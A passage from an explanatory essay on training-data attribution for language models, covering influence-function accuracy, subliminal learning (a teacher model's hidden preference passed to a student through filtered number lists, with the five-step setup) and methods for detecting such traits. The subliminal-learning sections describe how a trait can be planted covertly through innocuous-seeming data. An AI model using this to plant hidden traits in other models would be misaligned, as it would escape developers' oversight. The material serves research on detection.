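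MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which changing an example's weight slightly changes its effect only slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often meet it by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### Long runs and new seeds

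Training a language model from scratch has proved much harder to trace. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. The larger model learned to solve all 200 of them. The researchers then used MAGIC to attribute the models' loss on such problems to blocks of training data.

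| Training that MAGIC covered | Correlation with retraining (LDS) |
|---|---|
| 86 million parameters, full run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| 86 million parameters, windows of 25 steps | 0.99 |
| 152 million parameters, windows of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The full run failed because the numbers grew too large. At each step backwards, the quantity that MAGIC tracks grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. Nearly 45 per cent of the scores were not finite numbers. Lee and colleagues prevented this by capping the quantity at each step, but the resulting scores, 0.17 and 0.22 for two random seeds, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

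Influence functions worked well over short windows, but a score for a 100-step window measures only how a block of data affected the model during those steps, given everything it had learned before. It doesn't measure how the block contributed to the finished model. Accuracy disappeared when the researchers extended a window to 400 steps on the smaller model, though they also reduced the batch size, so the length may not be the only cause.

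The scores also depended on the run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block that helped in one run was little or no more likely than any other to help in the next. This fits the earlier findings about noise. Fixing the seed makes an accurate answer possible, but that answer may apply only to that seed.

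Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead treat training as random and aim to predict how the whole distribution of outputs across runs depends on the data. Suppose that with a certain example in the data, half the runs give an answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, while without the example every run gives it 0.5. The average is the same in both cases, so a method that predicts only the average would score the example at zero, although it changes the result of every run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions are a limiting case of tracing the training run in this framework, without assuming a single minimum. This gives influence functions a better theoretical basis in deep learning, but it doesn't remove the errors researchers have measured in practice.

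Groups of examples gave more stable results than single blocks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall, and this held across runs. They were also more than twice as common among the most harmful 5 per cent, so their high share of influential blocks didn't show whether either group helped on balance. To test this, the researchers deleted each group in turn while the skill was forming and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. Without the simple facts, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to lay out its answers.

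## What training-data attribution explains when the features are hidden

Lee and colleagues showed that their model depended on the worked examples by deleting them, but this did not show what the model had learned from them. An attribution can therefore be valid in two ways. It is causally valid if it correctly predicts how the model would differ without the example, and retraining tests only this. It is valid as an explanation if it also shows what the model learned from the example, so that people can predict what the model will do in other cases.

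Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a classifier that decides whether the animal in a photograph is a carnivore. It correctly labels a cat a carnivore, and an influence method picks out a training photograph of a tiger. A reader might guess that the classifier has learned to recognise the cat family, or that it treats stripes as a sign of a carnivore. The tiger photograph fits both guesses, but they lead to different predictions. A classifier that relies on stripes might also call a zebra a carnivore.

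The same photograph can suggest a different explanation when the prediction changes. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore, and the method again picks out the tiger. The reader may now see the tiger as a contrast and wonder why the classifier treated two similar animals differently. Jacovi and colleagues point out that in both cases the reader doesn't know how the model represents the relationship between the two pictures. People guess, and if they guess wrong, they find out only when the model does something they didn't expect.

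Jacovi and colleagues suggest letting people test their guesses on further cases. They count an explanation as successful if a reasonable search turns up no contradictions, even if it isn't completely faithful to the model. This standard is weaker than explanatory faithfulness, since the rounding account of addition would pass the test even for a machine that actually carries. It also requires people to have a plausible guess to test. They can easily list properties a cat and a tiger share, but sometimes the influential examples have no visible connection with the behaviour.

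### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for automated research, sets out the standard experiment:

1. Give a copy of a base model a trait, for instance with a hidden instruction to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
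2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more numbers to continue a list.
3. Discard answers that have the wrong format or any possible link to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the answers that remain.
5. Test the student for the trait, for instance by asking for its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used 30,000 lists of whole numbers below 1,000 for each animal. After training on lists from a teacher given such an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B named the teacher's animal in almost every answer.

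Several checks suggest that the lists contain no message a reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues asked other models to find the trait in the data, and put hundreds or thousands of examples in a model's prompt, but neither approach revealed it. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. The lists also pass on the trait only if the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. This restriction may be specific to very sparse data. Clément Dumas, an interpretability researcher, noted in a forum comment that effects can cross between models when the data is richer than numbers.

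Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the student and teacher need a shared starting point. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data is about.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can pass on a trait. Suppose the model writes the number *a* + *b*, its liking for owls is *b*, and both parameters start at 0. The teacher's *b* is 0.1, so it likes owls slightly and writes 0.1. The student has to match that number, so its loss is

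½(*a* + *b* − 0.1)²

The slope is −0.1 for each parameter, and a step of half the slope raises both by 0.05. The student now writes the right number and has half the teacher's liking for owls, although the training data never mentioned owls. If the student had instead been a model that wrote *a* − *b*, the same step would have lowered *b* to −0.05 and made it like owls less.

The general argument has the same form. Let **d** be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and **g** the gradient of the output on some input. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about **g** · **d**, so the student's step is proportional to (**g** · **d**)**g**. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is therefore proportional to

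(**g** · **d**)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher. The argument holds only for small differences and small steps, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice the trait.

In the two-parameter model, an attribution method could correctly show that training on the number 0.1 raised the student's liking for owls by 0.05. But nobody could work out why by studying the number. The parameter *b* affects both the numbers the model writes and its liking for owls, and people can discover this only by examining the model.

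### What in the lists carries the trait

Real models have billions of parameters, and researchers disagree about which connections matter. One proposal is that some words and numbers are entangled. A model scores a very large vocabulary using a much shorter list of activations, so raising the score of "owl" may also raise the score of an unrelated number such as "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that subliminal learning doesn't require this entanglement. They traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking these during training mostly removes the transfer, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

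This form of attribution is very fine-grained, because it identifies the individual numbers that passed on the teacher's preference for owls. It still doesn't explain why that preference would make the teacher more likely to produce one number than another at those positions.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such links have any meaning. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If meaningful links like this carry the trait, adding random noise to the model's weights should blur them and weaken the transfer. If the links are accidents of the weights, noise should create more of them and strengthen the transfer. When the researchers added the same noise to teacher and student, the shift in preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

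The result shows that accidental structure can carry a trait, but not that it does so in an ordinary model, because the noise may have created a new route instead of strengthening an existing one. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they ran only one version of the test and that the causal role of noise is uncertain. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often became more likely to show both the teacher's trait and related ones. Purely accidental links between traits and numbers wouldn't lead us to expect this on their own. But a student might first acquire the trait by accident and then extend it to related things through concepts it already has.

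The effect also depends on details of training that have nothing to do with the lists. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the LoRA weights, which limits how many independent directions fine-tuning can change. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after training on lists from a teacher that loved them, compared with 8.9 per cent before:

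| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" (rank 32) | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" (rank 8) | 97.9% | 13.0% | 0.9% |

For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues could recover most of the effect by switching on the added weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact. That may not hold for all models, because Cloud and colleagues found consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, where Hadley and Gultepe found almost complete transfer, so the necessary conditions are still unclear.

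These results show that attribution would miss some causes of a wolf-loving answer even if its scores were better. An attribution method divides credit only among the training examples, but the answer also depends on the base model, the rank of the added weights and a word in the system prompt. The same list of numbers could have a large influence in one training run and none in another.

### Looking for the trait in the data and in the student

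Hadley and Gultepe tested whether gradients, which influence functions rely on, would reveal the trait. They averaged the base model's gradients over each set of lists and compared the averages with the model's known activation directions for different animals.

Some of their teachers got their preference from steering (adding an animal's direction to the activations) instead of from an instruction. With lists from steered teachers, Gemma's gradients lined up with the right animal's direction, while the match was weaker in Llama. With lists from instructed teachers, the gradients revealed nothing useful in either model. The average activations never revealed the animal. The researchers admit that they probably wouldn't have recognised the signal without knowing the animals' directions beforehand.

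This did not test full influence functions, which also use the curvature of the loss and the gradient for a particular answer. A better method might rank the lists correctly. But Hadley and Gultepe note that even someone who traced the behaviour to the right data would not see how the two were related.

Comparing the model before and after training has been more informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For a student model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on numbers, the words that best matched the difference included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the student began writing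 about a "cozy cat coffee".

They gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it what the student's fine-tuning had been for. The agent answered "cat- and pet-centered content" and received the top grade. It was right about the trait but wrong about the data, which contained only numbers. Comparing the two models showed what had changed, but finding which data had caused the change would still have required attribution.

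The study covered only one model with a subliminal trait. It found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes such traces, so they may be harder to find in models with more varied training.

Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the changes to the weights. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several sets of data from one teacher, each for a different task. They assume that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills for each task change them by varying amounts. Their method favours directions with a large average change and little variation. If the different directions vary independently, it amounts to dividing the average by the variance:

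| Direction | Change in three runs | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1, 1.1, 0.8 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Coding skill | 9, 1, 5 | 5 | 10.7 | 0.47 |

In this invented example, the trait ranks far higher although its average change is only a fifth as large. In experiments on animal preferences, the method found the right direction without the researchers specifying what to look for. When they amplified that direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and hardly affected the model's task performance.

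The method always returns some direction, but Egan and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the direction is a trait. A harmless formatting habit might be just as consistent as a trait. People still have to amplify the direction, watch what the model does and name it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also identifies traits from the weight changes, but it uses directions that represent words in the base model, so it can only find traits that match one of those words.

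Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and their test cases include student models with subliminal traits. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. If so, a student model can acquire a love of cats by making more use of neurons that already had something to do with cats, without needing a new feature, and people may be able to interpret those existing neurons.

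### Influential passages and relevant ones

Even in ordinary text, the training passages that most affect a model's answer are often not ones people would call relevant. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages for the smallest model often shared little more than a few words with the prompt and answer, while those for the largest were more often related in theme. These 2023 results are for models that are now old, but they suggest that influence comes closer to people's idea of relevance as models improve.

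In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues looked at the same question for facts, using a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary text search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a fact. But training on the passages the influence method chose did more to make the model give the right answer. Some of these passages never stated the fact, and helped by strengthening more general expectations. For example, passages about other people's birthplaces might teach a model that the answer to "Where was she born?" should be a city. With larger models and more training data, the passages that influenced an answer more closely matched those that stated the fact.

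The two sets of passages serve different purposes. A journalist checking a claim needs a document that states it, while an engineer trying to change the model's answer needs the documents that affect it. A chatbot that displayed the most influential passages as its "sources" could therefore mislead the journalist, even if every influence score were accurate. OLMoTrace, a tool that finds training documents containing the same wording as an answer, has the opposite limitation because it doesn't estimate whether those documents affected the answer.

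### Attribution to a concept

A single answer has many properties, and a score for the whole answer mixes them together. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore ask which training examples strengthened a particular concept. They represent the concept as a direction **v** in the model's activations, **a**, and replace the gradient of the test loss in the usual formula with the gradient of

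**v** · **a**

which measures how active the concept is. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. They then removed the examples with the highest attribution scores and trained again. This lowered the rating, and choosing the examples by concept worked better than choosing them by ordinary influence. Training on only the top-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a higher "evil" rating than training on all of them. With a dataset of insecure code, the rating was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the data and at least ten times as high after training on the selected part.

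One of the harmful answers shows why the two methods differ. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by topic. With ordinary influence, the top topics included legal terms, tax relief and dining, while with concept influence they included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Ordinary influence may have correctly identified what made that exact text likely, since the text mentioned law, but it didn't identify where the malice came from, which was what the researchers cared about.

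The method needs a direction for the concept, and for "evil" somebody had to think of the concept first. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had already examined which training examples matter for learning a concept in a hidden layer. Researchers could also start from an unlabelled autoencoder feature, find the documents that strengthened it, and read them to work out what it stands for. This could work as long as the documents share something visible. For a feature learned through subliminal data, the documents would be lists of numbers that don't show a reader what the feature stands for.

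### Tracing data, weights and training together

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, attribute a prediction to training examples, parameters and training steps at the same time. Each training step changes the parameters a little, and each change moves the prediction a little, so the prediction is a sum:

final prediction = prediction before training + contributions of every example, through every parameter, at every step + effect of weight decay

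Adding up the terms for one example gives its total contribution, and adding up the terms for one layer shows how much of the learning happened there. For three small networks, the sum reproduced every decision the trained model made.

Eichin and colleagues applied this to a transformer that adds modulo 113, the task for which Nanda and colleagues had found the circular method. Once the network had memorised its training examples, a regular pattern appeared in the scores. At first, a training sum strongly influenced other sums whose answers differed from its own by an even number, and later the pattern shifted to longer cycles. This would look arbitrary without an account of the network's internals, but it makes sense to someone who knows that the network places numbers around circles and that different circles repeat at different intervals.

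The scores also suggested that the middle of the network learned a useful representation before the outer layers adapted to it. To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first layer of neurons from the trained network into an otherwise untrained one. This second network learned to solve new sums within 200 steps, whereas the original had needed almost 2,000 to get them all right.

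Here, attribution and internal analysis together explain more than either does alone. But a complete sum of contributions doesn't predict the effect of deleting data, because documents that repeat the same fact may share the credit for it. Eichin and colleagues say their framework is not designed to give causal explanations. When they used it to predict the effects of deletion, it did about as well as one standard method and slightly worse than another, and none of the methods performed well.

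The approach also loses detail in larger models. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers used 37 copies saved during training and sampled a new batch of text for each. They showed that learning shifted over time from the neuron layers towards attention, but they added up the contributions of all the text, so the result doesn't connect any document with any feature.

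Another option is to build a model that is easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, which is trained with labelled concepts built into its design, so every output score is an exact sum of contributions from its concepts. Its developers can see which concepts produced an answer, but they don't claim to estimate the causal influence of training data at the scale of trillions of tokens.

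### What developers want to know

Researchers have designed most attribution methods without asking anyone who might use them. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning outside academia, in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. They then surveyed 31 model developers. They identified developers as the main potential users, ahead of people who work with finished systems.

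The developers generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples, although most research has focused on single examples. This preference fits the evidence that the effect of deleting a single example is hard to measure. They also wanted explanations to be stable, and flexible enough to let them follow their own hunches when looking for a fault.

Following hunches is a sensible way to find a fault, but it carries the same risk as with the tiger photograph. A developer who suspects that stripes are the problem, and sees striped animals at the top of the list, may not check whether they share anything else. The study was also small, and the researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts. The researchers asked what people wanted but did not measure whether attribution helped them understand a model.

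### Causes, reasons and accidents

Training-data attribution can be valid even when researchers can't read a model's features, because they can test a claim about what would happen without certain data by retraining the model. Engineers could keep a student model from acquiring a teacher model's trait by leaving out the teacher's lists of numbers, without knowing which numbers carried the trait. Researchers do need access to the features to support a claim about content, such as that a model became hostile because it read stories about hostile machines. The stories may have had that effect through their plots, their style or a pattern that no reader would notice, much as a classifier can learn from non-robust features in a photograph.

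Without analysis of a model's internals, an attribution is at most a causal claim, and for large models it is often inaccurate. It also applies only to one model trained in one way. The work on system prompts and LoRA ranks shows how much such details can matter, so a claim that certain data caused a behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the starting model and the training method.

Analysing the model's internals as well can turn the causal claim into an explanation, but only if people can understand the connection between the data and the behaviour. They can understand every stage in the network that learned to add. In subliminal learning, they can see that the data is numbers and can often detect the student model's new preference for cats, but the connection between the two may be an accident of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe warn that if the relevant structure is noise, it may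 have no compact explanation.

Such a connection would have no description shorter than the weights that produce it, for people or for anyone else, so it would not be an alien concept. People can still understand the general mechanism, as the two-parameter model shows. But they can't expect a reason why owls are linked to 087, any more than they expect one for the digits in a friend's phone number.
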